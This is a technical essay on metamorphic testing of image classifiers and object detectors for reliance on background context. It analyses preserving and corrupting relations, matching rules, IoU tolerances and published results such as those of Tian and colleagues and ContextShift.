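Even if the edit is perfect and the fill is neutral, a changed label does not always indicate a fault, because context can be good evidence for the correct label.

Suppose the mouse on the desk is small and blurred, and the only possible labels are "mouse" and "remote control", which are equally common overall. The blurred shape is twice as common among remote controls as among mice, so the object alone gives odds of 1:2 against "mouse". The surroundings are ten times as common around mice as around remote controls, which gives odds of 10:1 in favour. If the two pieces of evidence are independent for each label, an ideal classifier multiplies them:

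(1:2) × (10:1) = 10:2 = 5:1.

The probability of "mouse" is therefore 5/6, and the classifier gives the right answer. The preserving edit removes the desk and leaves odds of 1:2, so the probability of "mouse" falls to 1/3 and the label changes to "remote control". The classifier violates the preserving relation even though it combined all the evidence correctly.

It also violates the corrupting relation. When the tester paints over the mouse, only the odds from the desk remain, and the probability of "mouse" rises to 10/11, or 0.91. The gap between the two labels grows from 0.67 to 0.82 because the blurred shape had been evidence against the right answer.

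With a third label, an ideal classifier can violate only the preserving relation. The table adds "stapler", which fits the desk but hardly fits the shape. Each number is how well a label fits the evidence relative to the other labels in that column, and the classifier multiplies the numbers in each row.

| Label | Fit with the object | Fit with the surroundings | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
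| mouse | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| remote control | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| stapler | 0.1 | 8 | 0.8 |

Given both the object and its surroundings, the classifier assigns "mouse" a probability of 0.78, which is 0.63 above the next label. Given the object alone, it ranks "remote control" first. Given the surroundings alone, it still ranks "mouse" first, but only 0.11 above "stapler", so it is less certain and the corrupting relation holds. The classifier needs both to favor "mouse" by a wide margin, because the desk makes "remote control" less likely and the object's shape does the same for "stapler".

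Whether a violation of this kind matters depends on where the model will be used. The 10:1 ratio comes from one collection of photographs. In homes where people leave remote controls beside their laptops, the ratio could be close to 1:1, and the same classifier would make many mistakes. Tian and colleagues mention a model that labelled any picture with a bright background "wolf". Brightness may have been excellent evidence of a wolf in the photographs that model learned from, but it would be useless for recognising a wolf in a forest.

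A tester can exclude such cases by showing each cut-out object alone to people who have not seen the photograph, and keeping only the objects they name correctly. The manual check by Tian and colleagues does not do this, because the students saw the original picture and its label while they judged the edited one. Showing the cut-outs alone would matter most for small objects, which are the hardest to recognise without the background.

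### Four imaginary models

The two relations together give more information than either alone. For example, four models might all label the photograph of the desk "mouse" but require different parts of it to do so. This example assumes that the edits are perfect, the fill is neutral, and a model's confidence stays the same as long as the photograph still contains what the model requires.

| What the model needs | Label without the surroundings | Label without the mouse | Preserving relation | Corrupting relation |
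|---|---|---|---|---|
| target only | mouse | something else | holds | holds |
| context only | something else | mouse | violated | violated |
| either suffices | mouse | mouse | holds | violated |
| both | something else | something else | violated | holds |

Each model produces a different pattern, so under these assumptions a tester could work backwards from the pattern to the model. Of NASNetLarge's 3,634 preserving violations, 383 also violate the corrupting relation. All its correct answers divide as follows:

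| Relations violated | Answers | Matching model |
|---|---|---|
| neither | about 37,260 | target only |
| both | 383 | context only |
| corrupting only | 443 | either suffices |
| preserving only | 3,251 | both needed |

Only 10.5% of the preserving violations match the model that uses context alone. The other 3,251 better fit a model that needs both the mouse and the desk, so it is misleading to say that those answers depend mainly on the background. They also fit a fill effect, in which a large patch of flat colour tends to disrupt the model. The label then changes under both edits, which violates the preserving relation and satisfies the corrupting one.

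The figure of 383 may nevertheless be too low, because any drop in certainty satisfies the corrupting relation. Suppose a model gets nearly all its evidence for "mouse" from the desk and a little from the mouse. Removing the desk changes its label, but removing the mouse only makes it slightly less certain of the same label. The tester therefore counts it among the 3,251, together with models that depend on both.

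The score in the preprint avoids this problem. For an edit that removes the object, it is

[max(0, p − p′)/p] × max(0, 1/j − 1/j′),

where p is the probability of the correct label and j its rank among all labels, and p′ and j′ are the same quantities after the edit. A high score means that the answer depended on the object. If the correct label stays in first place, the second factor is 0, so the score is 0 however far the probability falls. If "mouse" drops from 0.70 to 0.35 and from first place to second, the score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A tester who prefers the simpler yes-or-no relation can get much the same benefit by recording changes of label separately from drops in certainty.

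If violations of the two relations were independent, about 73 of NASNetLarge's answers would violate both. The actual number is five times as high. Reliance on context would produce such an excess, but so would small objects, for which answers violate both relations more often, and blurred objects that count against the right label.

The pattern also helps explain why the most accurate classifiers had more corrupting violations. Of MobileNet's 222 corrupting violations, 195 also violate the preserving relation and 27 violate the corrupting relation alone. NASNetLarge has 443 that violate the corrupting relation alone. Violations of this kind account for about 1.0 of the 1.4 percentage points between the two models' corrupting rates. The more accurate model may have learned to recognise many objects both directly and from their usual surroundings, so that it can still recognise them when either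 is missing. However, a second mouse outside the box would give the same pattern, and the manual check found many edits of that kind.

### What a pass can hide

A false negative is an answer that relies on context but passes the test. Tian and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, because it is hard to know which features a network used. They add that a change in certainty can come from features the edit introduced as well as those it removed.

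The table of imaginary models shows some false negatives. A model for which either the target features or the context is enough passes the preserving test, and a model that uses mostly context can pass the corrupting test. The strip of context inside a bounding box can also keep the label unchanged.

A classifier's answer can also depend on something being absent. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) trained a classifier to distinguish sheep from cows, and planted a coloured patch that marked the sheep. The classifier learned to use the patch and often labelled sheep without it as cows. Suppose the patch lies outside the box around the animal and the classifier uses only the patch. Painting over a sheep's surroundings then removes the patch and changes the label to "cow", so the test correctly reports a violation. A picture of a cow has no patch before or after the edit,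 so its label stays "cow" and it passes, even though the classifier didn't use the cow. The corrupting relation can detect this, provided the fill doesn't happen to lower the classifier's certainty.

The sheep without a patch are the clearest evidence of the shortcut, but the test that Tian and colleagues describe excludes them because the classifier labels them wrongly. Excluding wrong answers also affects one of their own motivating examples, a backdoored model. An attacker trains such a model to give a chosen label to any picture with, say, a yellow square in the background. Ordinary photographs have no yellow square for the test to remove. A picture with the square gets the attacker's label, which is normally wrong, so the tester leaves it out. To catch the backdoor, the tester would have to include wrong answers and have a picture with the square.

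Researchers can measure false negatives by planting a shortcut, because they then know what the model has learned to use. Several studies have tested explanation methods of the same general kind as LIME this way. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) put all the birds on sky and all the dogs in a bamboo forest, and compared the highlighted areas with the background that the model was supposed to have learned. On the more lenient of two comparisons, the similarity was between 0.78 and 0.98, while random highlighting scored almost 0, so the methods did pick up the background. People who saw the explanations still differed widely in how they rated the faulty model, which suggests that a correct explanation does not always lead to a sound decision.

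A shortcut is harder to find when the tester doesn't know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tests this with a tag, a stripe or a slight blur that accompanies one class of image. It distinguishes testers who know the signal from those who don't and have only images without it. The preserving relation has an advantage because it removes all the surroundings at once, so the tester doesn't need to suspect the tag. But it can't reveal the tag if no test image contains one, and it can't isolate a blur that covers the whole image, because the blur also affects the target.

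These studies evaluate explanations, but the same approach would work for the two relations. The tester would train one classifier with birds on sky and dogs on bamboo, and a second with the backgrounds shuffled so that they don't predict the animal. Placing birds on bamboo would confirm that the first classifier relies on the background. The false-negative rate is the share of its background-based answers that pass the test. The false-alarm rate is the share of the second classifier's answers that violate the relation, including violations caused by the fill. Repeating the test with different fills would show which one causes the fewest errors.

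From these two rates, a tester could work out how much a violation or a pass should change their mind. Suppose, with invented figures, that the test flags 85% of answers that rest on context and 12% of those that don't, and that 100 of 1,000 answers from an ordinary classifier rest on context. The test would flag 85 of these and 108 of the other 900, so a violation would raise the probability that an answer rests on context from 10% to 44% (85 of 193). Of the 807 answers that pass, 15 would rest on context, so a pass would lower the probability to about 2%.

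The real rates would depend on how strong the planted shortcut was. A classifier trained with every bird on sky can ignore the birds completely, and the test should catch this more easily than the partial reliance on the background that ordinary photographs probably produce. Planting the background in only 70% or 90% of the training pictures would show how quickly detection declines as the shortcut weakens.

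## Adapting the relations to object detection

An object detector's bounding box shows only where the detector places the object, not which parts of the image the detector used. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, covered random parts of photographs and recorded how the detections changed. They found that detectors also use regions outside the box, such as the poles when they detect skis and the tap when they detect a sink. Testers therefore have the same reason to separate target from context with detectors as they do with classifiers.

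Tian and colleagues sketch both relations for detectors near the end of their journal article:

- MR-3, the corrupting relation: if the tester corrupts only the features of the target object, the detector should return a different label and location, or the same label and location with less certainty.
- MR-4, the preserving relation: if the tester keeps the features of the target object and corrupts the others, the detector should return the same label and location.

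A footnote calls these initial proposals, with definitions that still need polishing and an effectiveness that still needs thorough evaluation.

### Trying the wording on cases

Suppose a detector reports the mouse on the desk with confidence 0.99, and the tester paints over the mouse in grey.

Ideally, no record remains in that place, since there is no longer a mouse to find. But MR-3 requires a result with a different label and location, or with less certainty, and a missing record has no label, location or certainty. The tester therefore has to add a rule that a missing record satisfies the relation.

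The detector might instead put a box labelled "remote control" on the grey patch, so that the label is different but the location is the same. Read literally, MR-3 requires both to differ, so this output violates it, although a new label alone satisfies the corrupting relation for classifiers. Requiring a "different label or location" would fit the purpose better.

MR-3 holds if the detector still reports a mouse in the same place and its confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.98, even though the box now contains only grey paint. The relation for classifiers is just as lenient, but a single-label classifier must output a label even for a bare desk, whereas a detector can return an empty list.

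MR-4 has the opposite fault. If "the same location" means the same coordinates, a box that moves by one pixel violates the relation. If "the same label" applies to the whole output, the detector also violates it by correctly no longer reporting the keyboard that the tester has painted over.

### Matching records across two images

The tester can avoid the problem with the keyboard by comparing single records instead of complete lists. Tian and colleagues already did this in their 2019 preprint, where they ran a version of both relations on detectors. For each record, they find the annotated object with the same label and the highest IoU with the record's box. They keep or remove only this object, which they call the associated object. If a photograph shows two dogs, the tester edits only the dog that the record marks, because editing both would leave it unclear which one the detector had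 used.

After the edit, the detector returns a new list, and nothing in it indicates which new record corresponds to the old one. The preprint's rule is to take the new record that has the highest IoU with the associated object, whatever its label. This can pick the wrong record, because detectors sometimes return two overlapping boxes with different labels for one object. Suppose the tester changes the desk and keeps the mouse, and the new list contains these two records:

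| New record | IoU with the mouse | Similarity of class probabilities | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| remote control | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| mouse | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.665 |

Under the preprint's rule, the tester compares the old record with "remote control" and concludes that the label has changed, although the detector still reports a mouse in nearly the same place.

Petsiuk and colleagues faced the same matching problem in their explanations. For each new record, they multiply the IoU by the cosine similarity of the two lists of class probabilities and, if the detector provides it, by the new record's objectness, which is the probability that the box contains any object. They then choose the record with the highest product. A low value for any factor makes the product low. In the example, this method picks the mouse.

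Cosine similarity depends only on the proportions between the class probabilities. If the probability of "mouse" fell from 0.90 to 0.45 and all the other probabilities also halved, the similarity would still be 1. *BSED* (2023), which presents a related explanation method, instead uses the new record's score for the target's class. This score would fall by half, so it is better for a test meant to detect lost confidence.

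### How far a box may move

A detector's boxes can move even when the picture's content stays the same. Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, placed COCO photographs in a black frame and moved them by at most one pixel, without cropping anything. In one photograph, an animal's label switched between "elephant" and "cow".

Manfredi and Wang measured the overall effect with average precision (AP), a standard score that rewards a detector for finding real objects and penalises it for reporting false ones. AP₅₀ counts a box as correct if its IoU with the real object's box is at least 0.5. The AP₅₀ of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, was 55.7 out of 100 when they chose the worst shift for each image and 62.1 when they chose the best. These are extremes, but they show that a tester who demands identical output will find violations that have nothing to do with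 context.

A minimum IoU provides the necessary tolerance, and it adjusts to the size of the object. If a box of width w moves sideways by d pixels, the IoU between its old and new positions is

(w − d)/(w + d),

which stays at or above 0.5 as long as d is at most w/3. A box around a ball that is 12 pixels wide may therefore move by 4 pixels, and a box around a bus that is 300 pixels wide may move by 100.

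Under stricter IoU limits, a slight shift in a box is more likely to count as an error, especially for small objects. In *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations*, Borji (2022) shifted every box from the detector Mask R-CNN by one pixel in a random direction. AP₅₀ fell by about 1.5%. The usual COCO score (mAP), which averages over IoU limits from 0.5 to 0.95, fell by 8.4% overall and by 23.1% for objects smaller than 32 × 32 pixels. A limit of 0.5 is therefore sensible for the relations, especially since small objects already produced more violations in classification.

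The tester must also decide whether to compare the two boxes with each other or each of them with the annotation. Suppose the object is 100 pixels wide, and the predicted box is 20 pixels too far left before the edit and 20 pixels too far right afterwards. Its IoU with the annotation is 80/120, or 0.67, both times, but the IoU between the two boxes is only 60/140, or 0.43. Comparing each box with the annotation shows whether the detector still locates the object equally well, but it can miss a change in the detector's answer that comparing the boxes with each other would show.

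A one-pixel shift is also a useful control. If a record disappears or changes its label when the tester only shifts the picture, then the same failure after a background change is weak evidence that the detector relies on the background.

### Neighbouring objects

Objects in a photograph often overlap, and then no rectangle can separate them. The box around a motorcycle, for example, usually contains its rider's legs. Keeping everything in the box therefore keeps part of the rider as context, while painting over the box damages the rider too. Masks that follow each object's outline avoid most of this problem.

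Overlap also complicates the matching. If one of two dogs lying side by side disappears from the detector's output, the record for the other dog may have a high enough IoU with the missing dog's old box to be counted as a match. The tester can avoid this by assigning each new record to the visible dog it overlaps most and, when checking for one dog, ignoring records assigned to the other.

MR-3 also does not specify what should happen to the records of other objects. The corrupting edit leaves those objects in the picture, but their records can change if the target was part of their context. For instance, removing the mouse may make the detector less confident about the keyboard. This drop in confidence is evidence about how the detector finds keyboards, and a tester interested in this should run a separate test with the keyboard as the target.

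### The confidence threshold

The confidence threshold distorts both relations. With a threshold of 0.5, a detection whose confidence falls from 0.51 to 0.49 when the background changes violates the preserving relation, while one that falls from 0.99 to 0.51 satisfies it. Under the corrupting relation, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a success, although the detector has hardly reacted to the loss of the object.

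The remedy is to run the detector with a very low threshold, save all the candidates with their confidences, and apply the normal threshold afterwards. The tester can then see whether a missing record lost nearly all its confidence or fell just below the normal threshold. Leaving out source records that barely clear the threshold also helps.

### A more exact version

The following version of the two relations is one way to settle the questions above. It does not come from Tian and colleagues, and nobody has evaluated it.

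Let t be the normal confidence threshold, such as 0.5. The tester selects a record with label l, box b and confidence c from the source image. The record must have an IoU of at least 0.5 with its associated object, and c must be at least t + 0.1. The tester then edits the image and looks for new records that meet three conditions:

- The label is l.
- The IoU with b is at least 0.5.
- The record does not overlap another visible object of the same class more than it overlaps the associated object's region.

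Let c′ be the highest confidence among these records, or 0 if there are none. The relations are then:

- preserving relation: c′ ≥ t
- corrupting relation: c′ < t

The detector should still report the object when only the background has changed, and should stop reporting it when the object is gone. In the earlier cases, the corrupting relation now holds if no record remains or if the new label is "remote control". It is violated if the mouse is still reported at 0.98. The margin of 0.1 excludes the record at 0.51.

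This corrupting relation is stricter than MR-3 because a loss of confidence is not enough if the detector still reports the object. The stricter requirement is fair only if the edit hides the object completely. If part of the mouse is still visible, the detection may be correct, so the tester should discard the image or require only a clear drop in confidence. The limits of 0.5 and 0.1 are conventions, and the tester should set them before seeing any results. Reporting c and c′ alongside the verdict lets others apply different limits.

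### The version Tian and colleagues ran

The 2019 preprint uses a graded score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. For each record, the tester makes up to 38 edits, which fall into six groups:

| Edit | Number | Weight of each edit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the object, paste it onto another background | 12 | 1/36 |
| Keep the object, blend it into another background | 12 | 1/36 |
| Keep the object, turn the rest grey | 1 | 1/3 |
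| Remove the object, fill with one colour | 9 | 1/27 |
| Remove the object, fill with an inpainting program | 2 | 1/6 |
| Remove the object, fill with the mean or median of nearby pixels | 2 | 1/6 |

The backgrounds are twelve images from an online search for the word "background". Mean and median filling uses the pixels between an object's mask and its box, so it works only if the dataset provides both masks and boxes. Because the preprint counts each group equally within its relation, the single grey edit has the same weight as all twelve pasted backgrounds together.

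For each edit, Tian and colleagues compare how well the old and new boxes fit the associated object. Let IoU be the fit of the original record and IoU′ the fit of the matching record after the edit. For an edit that keeps the object, the value is

1 − max(0, IoU − IoU′)/IoU

if the label stays the same, and 0 if it changes. For an edit that removes the object, it is

max(0, IoU − IoU′)/IoU.

The tester takes the weighted average for each kind of edit. The object-relevancy score is the mean of the two averages and runs from 0 to 1. A high score is supposed to mean that the detection depends on the object.

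Suppose a detector finds the motorcycle with an IoU of 0.9. When an edit changes the background, the label stays the same and the IoU drops to 0.6, so the value for that edit is 1 − 0.3/0.9 = 0.667. When an edit removes the motorcycle, the best-fitting record has an IoU of 0.45, which gives 0.45/0.9 = 0.5. If all edits of each kind give these values, the score is their mean, (0.667 + 0.5)/2 = 0.583.

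The removal formula does not include the label, so the record with an IoU of 0.45 might be the rider. In that case the detector has correctly stopped reporting the motorcycle, so the removal value should be 1 and the score 0.833. In a crowded picture, the formula can penalise a detector because another object is where the target was.

Neither formula includes confidence. If the detector's confidence in the motorcycle falls from 0.99 to 0.30 on every new background but the label and box stay the same, the preserving value is still 1, the best possible. If the same fall happens after the motorcycle is removed, the removal value is 0, the worst possible, even though lower certainty is an outcome that MR-3 accepts. A very low threshold also tends to lower the removal value, because the list will often contain a weak candidate near the old position.

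The preprint calls both values distances, but the preserving value is a similarity. It is 1 when nothing has changed, whereas the distance between two identical outputs should be 0. This doesn't affect the score, because a high value is good under both formulas. But a tester who applied the preprint's general definition, in which the preserving relation holds if the distance stays below a limit, would fail the most stable detections.

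### Results on COCO and VOC

Tian and colleagues tested ten pairings of a detector and a dataset, using 5,000 images from COCO and 4,952 from PASCAL VOC, which has 20 kinds of object. They counted how many well-located detections, those with an IoU of at least 0.5, had a score of 0.5 or less. The names in brackets are the networks that extract features for the detector, and mAP is its accuracy on the dataset.

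| Dataset | Detector | mAP | Well-located detections | Score of 0.5 or less | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | 0.370 | 9,819 | 2,648 | 27.0% |
| COCO | SSD (ResNet-50) | 0.306 | 15,557 | 3,296 | 21.2% |
| COCO | YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | 0.370 | 14,919 | 2,248 | 15.1% |
| COCO | YOLOv3 (MobileNets) | 0.280 | 15,281 | 4,450 | 29.1% |
| VOC | Faster R-CNN | 0.783 | 918 | 260 | 28.3% |
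| VOC | SSD (MobileNets) | 0.754 | 10,046 | 2,156 | 21.5% |
| VOC | SSD (VGG-16) | 0.792 | 8,063 | 1,162 | 14.4% |
| VOC | SSD (ResNet-50) | 0.801 | 9,821 | 1,645 | 16.7% |
| VOC | YOLOv3 (MobileNets) | 0.758 | 10,708 | 1,865 | 17.4% |
| VOC | YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | 0.815 | 10,610 | 906 | 8.5% |

The share of low scores ranges from 8.5% to 29.1%. The row for Faster R-CNN on VOC needs caution because it has only 918 well-located detections, about 6% of the 14,976 annotated objects in the images. A detector that found so few objects could not reach an mAP of 0.783, so the 918 must be only part of its output. Tian and colleagues do not explain why the count is so low.

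Accuracy accounts for some of the differences. The most accurate detector on VOC has the lowest share of low scores, and the least accurate one on COCO has the highest. But on COCO, Faster R-CNN has a share of 27.0% and the Darknet version of YOLOv3 has a share of 15.1%, although they have the same accuracy.

The three SSD and YOLOv3 designs tested on both datasets all have more low scores on COCO. These detectors may rely more on context there, but the matching rule could also explain the difference. COCO has about seven objects per image and VOC about three, so a removed object on COCO is more likely to be wrongly matched to a neighbour.

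The cutoff of 0.5 also makes the shares hard to interpret. A detection scores 0.5 or less when its preserving and removal averages add up to 1 or less. Suppose a detector reports a motorcycle on every background, with an equally good box, and still reports it after the tester has removed the motorcycle. The preserving average is 1. If the removal edits shift the box slightly, the removal average might be 0.02, and the score is 0.51. The detection is not counted, even though it clearly fails the corrupting relation. The count therefore consists mainly of detections that do badly under the preserving relation, or fairly badly under both.

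Other features of the test raise the count. Edits that place the object on a new image carry two thirds of the preserving weight, and new scenery can disturb a detector whether or not it relied on the old scenery. The five students who rated answers for the preprint saw only classifications, so nobody checked whether the low-scoring detections had relied on context. The shares are best used to find detections worth examining, and they are weak evidence of how often detectors depend on the background.

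### Inserting and deleting objects

Other testers of detectors keep the scene and change one object in it, then check the whole list of detections. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) does this by inserting an object, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Object Removal for Testing Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, by removing one. Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Generate Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems*, define a relation for each kind of edit. Their tool, V2XGen, tests systems in which several vehicles share data from LiDAR, a laser scanner that records the surroundings as a cloud of points. If D(s) is the list of detections for scene s, the two relations are:

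- insertion: D(s with the new object) = D(s) plus the new object
- deletion: D(s without the old object) = D(s) minus the old object

The deletion relation covers the corrupting relation, since the system should no longer report the missing object. Unlike MR-3, it also requires the rest of the list to stay the same.

Guo and colleagues do not require strict equality, because slight drift in the detections would then cause many false alarms. The problem comes partly from the relations themselves, which add or subtract the object's annotated box, while a detector's own box almost never matches the annotation exactly. Guo and colleagues use a softer criterion based on AP, in which a box counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. *MultiTest* (2024) uses the same solution for systems that combine a camera with LiDAR, as does *TigAug* (2025) for traffic lights, on the grounds that mAP compensates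 for small shifts of a box. Borji's results suggest that this holds only if the IoU threshold is low. Traffic lights usually take up few pixels, and with strict thresholds a shift of one pixel greatly lowers a detector's score on small objects.

AP also summarises a whole list, so it can obscure the loss of a single object. If a system still finds nineteen of twenty cars after an edit, its score barely falls, although the missing car may be the one directly ahead. The record-by-record comparison in the 2019 preprint would reveal that loss.

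If a tester deletes a car from LiDAR data by removing only its points, an empty shadow remains where the car blocked the laser. V2XGen fills the shadow by simulating the laser and reconstructing the road and any objects that the car had hidden. This makes the scene more realistic, but it can also cause a false alarm. If the deleted car had been blocking the view of another one, the system may now detect the second car. That detection is correct, but it is missing from D(s), so the test counts it as an error.

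## Experiments that change the surroundings of detected objects

Since 2018, researchers have run versions of the preserving test on detectors by pasting foreign objects into photographs and giving the original objects new backgrounds. Some experiments compare the new detections with the old ones, while others compare them with human annotations.

### Pasting an object into a photograph

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph and pasted it into a picture of a living room, a procedure they call object transplanting. As they moved the elephant around the room, a version of Faster R-CNN often failed to detect it and once labelled it "chair". With the elephant in some positions, the detector also no longer detected a cup or a book, and in one position it relabelled a chair as a couch.

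To see how common such effects were, they pasted objects into 29 images and moved them in steps of 5 pixels. At each position, they paired old and new boxes of the same class and averaged their overlap, counting a missing box as 0. This average fell below 0.5 in 20.6% of positions, often because the pasted object covered something else. When they counted only positions where it covered none of the original boxes, the figure was 4.5%. The 0.5 limit is lenient, because a picture with five objects can lose two of them and still score 0.6. With a limit of 0.95, the figure was 9%.

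In one example, which amounts to a small preserving test, Rosenfeld and colleagues changed the pixels around a partly visible cat without changing the cat itself. YOLOv3 first labelled the cat "zebra". The label stayed the same when they blacked out everything outside the detector's box, and changed to "cat" when they also blacked out the pixels around the cat inside the box. When they then put random noise outside the box, the label became "dog", so the test's result depends on what fills the background.

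*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* turned object transplanting into an automatic test with a tool called MetaOD. Let d(i) be the list of detections for image i, let i′ be the same image with an object added, and let r be the record for the added object. The relation is

mAP(d(i), d(i′) − r) = 100%,

where the old list serves as the answer key for the new one. MetaOD ignores r because a detector might fail to recognise a badly blended object, and that would say little about its ordinary performance. The added object must not overlap any of the others, so the detector should still find all of them.

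A detector can report an object that isn't there and still satisfy the relation's 100% requirement, as long as that false detection has the lowest confidence. A false detection lowers AP only if its confidence is higher than that of some correct detection.

MetaOD takes its objects from 1,000 COCO photographs and discards the smallest 90%, which are often blurred or incomplete. For each background picture, it chooses an object that resembles those of the same class already there, scales it to their average size, and places it near an existing object. In a pilot with eight detectors, this placement caused 2,529 errors, compared with 1,454 for random placement. When an insertion causes an error, MetaOD makes the test images more varied by moving the object towards the centre of the other objects for as long as the error persists.

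The full test used 500 background pictures, four commercial services (from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft) and four public models. It found errors in 38,345 of 292,206 images, or 13.1%, with rates between 10.5% and 15.6% for the individual detectors. This overall rate slightly overstates how often inserting an object causes an error. According to the published counts, 28,959 of the 282,820 first insertions caused errors, or 10.2%. The other 9,386 images had a moved object, and all of them caused errors because the total leaves out moves that made the error disappear.

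A manual check of about 800 failures found missed objects and detections of objects that weren't there, but no wrong labels or badly placed boxes. The counts don't measure how far a detector's confidence fell. They also don't measure how much a detector relied on the original scene, because nearly all of that scene is still there.

### New backgrounds for the same objects

In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) kept all the annotated objects in 4,952 photographs from the COCO 2017 validation set and replaced everything else with a plain colour, a smooth gradient or low-frequency noise, which looks like soft, irregular blotches. They tested five detectors: Faster R-CNN, YOLO26M and three transformer models (Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE).

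The table gives changes relative to the unaltered photographs, averaged over the five detectors, with the range for missed objects in brackets. The last column shows how much of its original AP a detector kept.

| New background | Missed objects | All detections | False positives | AP kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain colour | +13.3% (−2.7% to +42.6%) | −15.8% | −41.4% | 95% |
| gradient | +19.6% (+6.2% to +51.3%) | −17.2% | −36.8% | 91% |
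| noise | +32.4% (+10.8% to +67.1%) | −27.6% | −52.2% | 82% |

Plain-colour backgrounds harmed detection the least. YOLO26M even missed slightly fewer objects on them than in the original photographs, perhaps because a plain background removes clutter as well as useful context.

Zlotnikov and colleagues took natural backgrounds from Places365, a collection of photographs sorted into 365 kinds of scene. They chose 1,079 COCO images, each with a single annotated object from one of 30 classes, such as bus, cat or laptop, and pasted each object onto 30 scenes.

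| Detector | Missed objects | All detections | False positives | AP kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90.2% | −44.2% | −60.8% | 81% |
| D-FINE | +151.5% | −31.2% | −33.2% | 87% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227.1% | −34.9% | −41.8% | 89% |
| RF-DETR | +183.9% | −42.9% | −53.2% | 78% |
| YOLO26M | +158.6% | −36.3% | −47.8% | 93% |

The two tables use different image sets, so they do not show that natural scenes are ten times as harmful as plain colour. A large, solitary bus is easy to find in its original photograph. If a detector misses very few such objects to begin with, a few new misses produce a huge percentage increase.

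A second run, with natural backgrounds, allows a fairer comparison. It used the same 4,952 images as the plain-colour test and scored one randomly chosen object in each. Missed objects rose by between 23.5% and 71.8%, and by 46% on average. The increase was larger than on plain colour for every detector, so natural scenes do seem to be harder, by a factor closer to three or four than to ten. This agrees with Li's experiment on classifiers, in which real backgrounds lowered accuracy much more than flat grey did.

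The drop in false positives is less informative. Zlotnikov and colleagues used only natural backgrounds in which they had found no detectable objects. The original photographs contain unlabelled objects and lookalikes that a detector can report by mistake, and the new backgrounds contain few or none. False positives should therefore drop even for a detector that ignores context, and this drop accounts for part of the fall in detections.

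The missed objects are evidence about the preserving relation, but they aren't a count of violations, because Zlotnikov and colleagues compare both sets of detections with human annotations and report the net change. If a detector loses 15 objects on a new background and finds 5 it had missed before, its misses rise by only 10, although it violated the relation 15 times.

They also moved, rotated and resized single objects within their original photographs, and used LaMa to fill the holes. Rotation and resizing change the target, so only the moves test the effect of context. Detectors kept 94% of their AP on the moved objects. The summary gives the average change in missed objects as −16.4%, which lies outside its own range of −0.2% to +40.7%. The results for the individual detectors average +16.4%, so the minus sign is probably a misprint.

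### Lost confidence or no detection at all

A detector can miss an object because its confidence falls below the threshold (0.25 in these tests) or because it no longer places a box there. To separate these cases, Zlotnikov and colleagues counted the objects that had at least one candidate, which they define as a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.01.

The share of objects with a candidate fell by 22.5% in the natural scenes that suited the object least. For objects that had a candidate both before and after the edit, average confidence fell by only 3.3%. Lowering the threshold almost to zero recovered some of the missed objects, but many were still missed. On plain colour, the share of objects with a candidate fell by 2.8% and average confidence fell by 3.0%.

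The confidence figure leaves out the worst cases. If the confidence for a mouse drops from 0.60 to 0.005, the mouse no longer has a candidate and isn't included in the average. The results rule out that most missed objects had fallen only slightly below the threshold, so lowering the threshold will not bring most of them back. They don't show that the detectors failed to form any candidate internally, because a very large drop in confidence would produce the same results.

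### Why average precision can hide missed objects

Faster R-CNN missed 227% more objects on natural backgrounds, yet it kept 89% of its AP. Part of the explanation is that a small number of misses can more than triple without greatly reducing the number of objects found. For example, if the detector originally missed 5 of every 100 objects, a 227% increase would raise that to about 16. It would then find 84 objects instead of 95, a loss of about 12%, which is close to the 11% loss in AP.

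AP can also hide a real loss because it rewards a fall in false positives. It is the area under a curve that plots precision, the share of detections that are correct, against recall, the share of objects found. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 objects and also reports 30 that aren't there. If correct and false detections are evenly mixed at every level of confidence, precision is 90/120 = 0.75 throughout, and

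AP = 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675.

On a new background, the detector finds only 80 objects but reports just 10 false ones. Precision rises to 80/90 = 0.889, and

AP = 0.80 × 0.889 = 0.711.

Average precision (AP) can rise even when the number of missed objects doubles, if false positives fall enough. A new background without lookalikes produces this kind of fall, so a tester who changes backgrounds should report missed objects separately, along with the number missed before the edit.

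### Measuring how well an object fits a scene

Zlotnikov and colleagues also wanted to know whether a detector does better when the new scene suits the object. They measured the fit with normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often an object and a kind of scene occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

NPMI(o, p) = log₂[P(o, p) / (P(o)P(p))] / −log₂ P(o, p).

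P(o) is the share of all photographs that contain object o, P(p) is the share that show scene p, and P(o, p) is the share that do both. The measure stays between −1 and 1 only if P(o, p) is a share of all photographs, but the article describes P(o, p) as a share of the photographs of scene p.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show an office, 50 contain a computer mouse, and 40 show a mouse in an office. By chance, we would expect 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 of the photographs to show both, or 5 of them. The actual share is 0.04, eight times as high, so

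NPMI = log₂ 8 / −log₂ 0.04 = 3 / 4.64 = 0.65.

With 5 such photographs, as expected by chance, the result would be 0. With only 1, it would be −0.23.

The real values come from running the detector YOLO-World on about 1.8 million Places365 photographs to find the 80 COCO classes. Pizza has a value of 0.87 with pizzerias and −0.18 with Zen gardens. A detector may itself be more likely to report a mouse when the photograph contains a desk, which would exaggerate the association. Values calculated from the output of the five tested detectors correlated with those from YOLO-World at 0.68 to 0.78.

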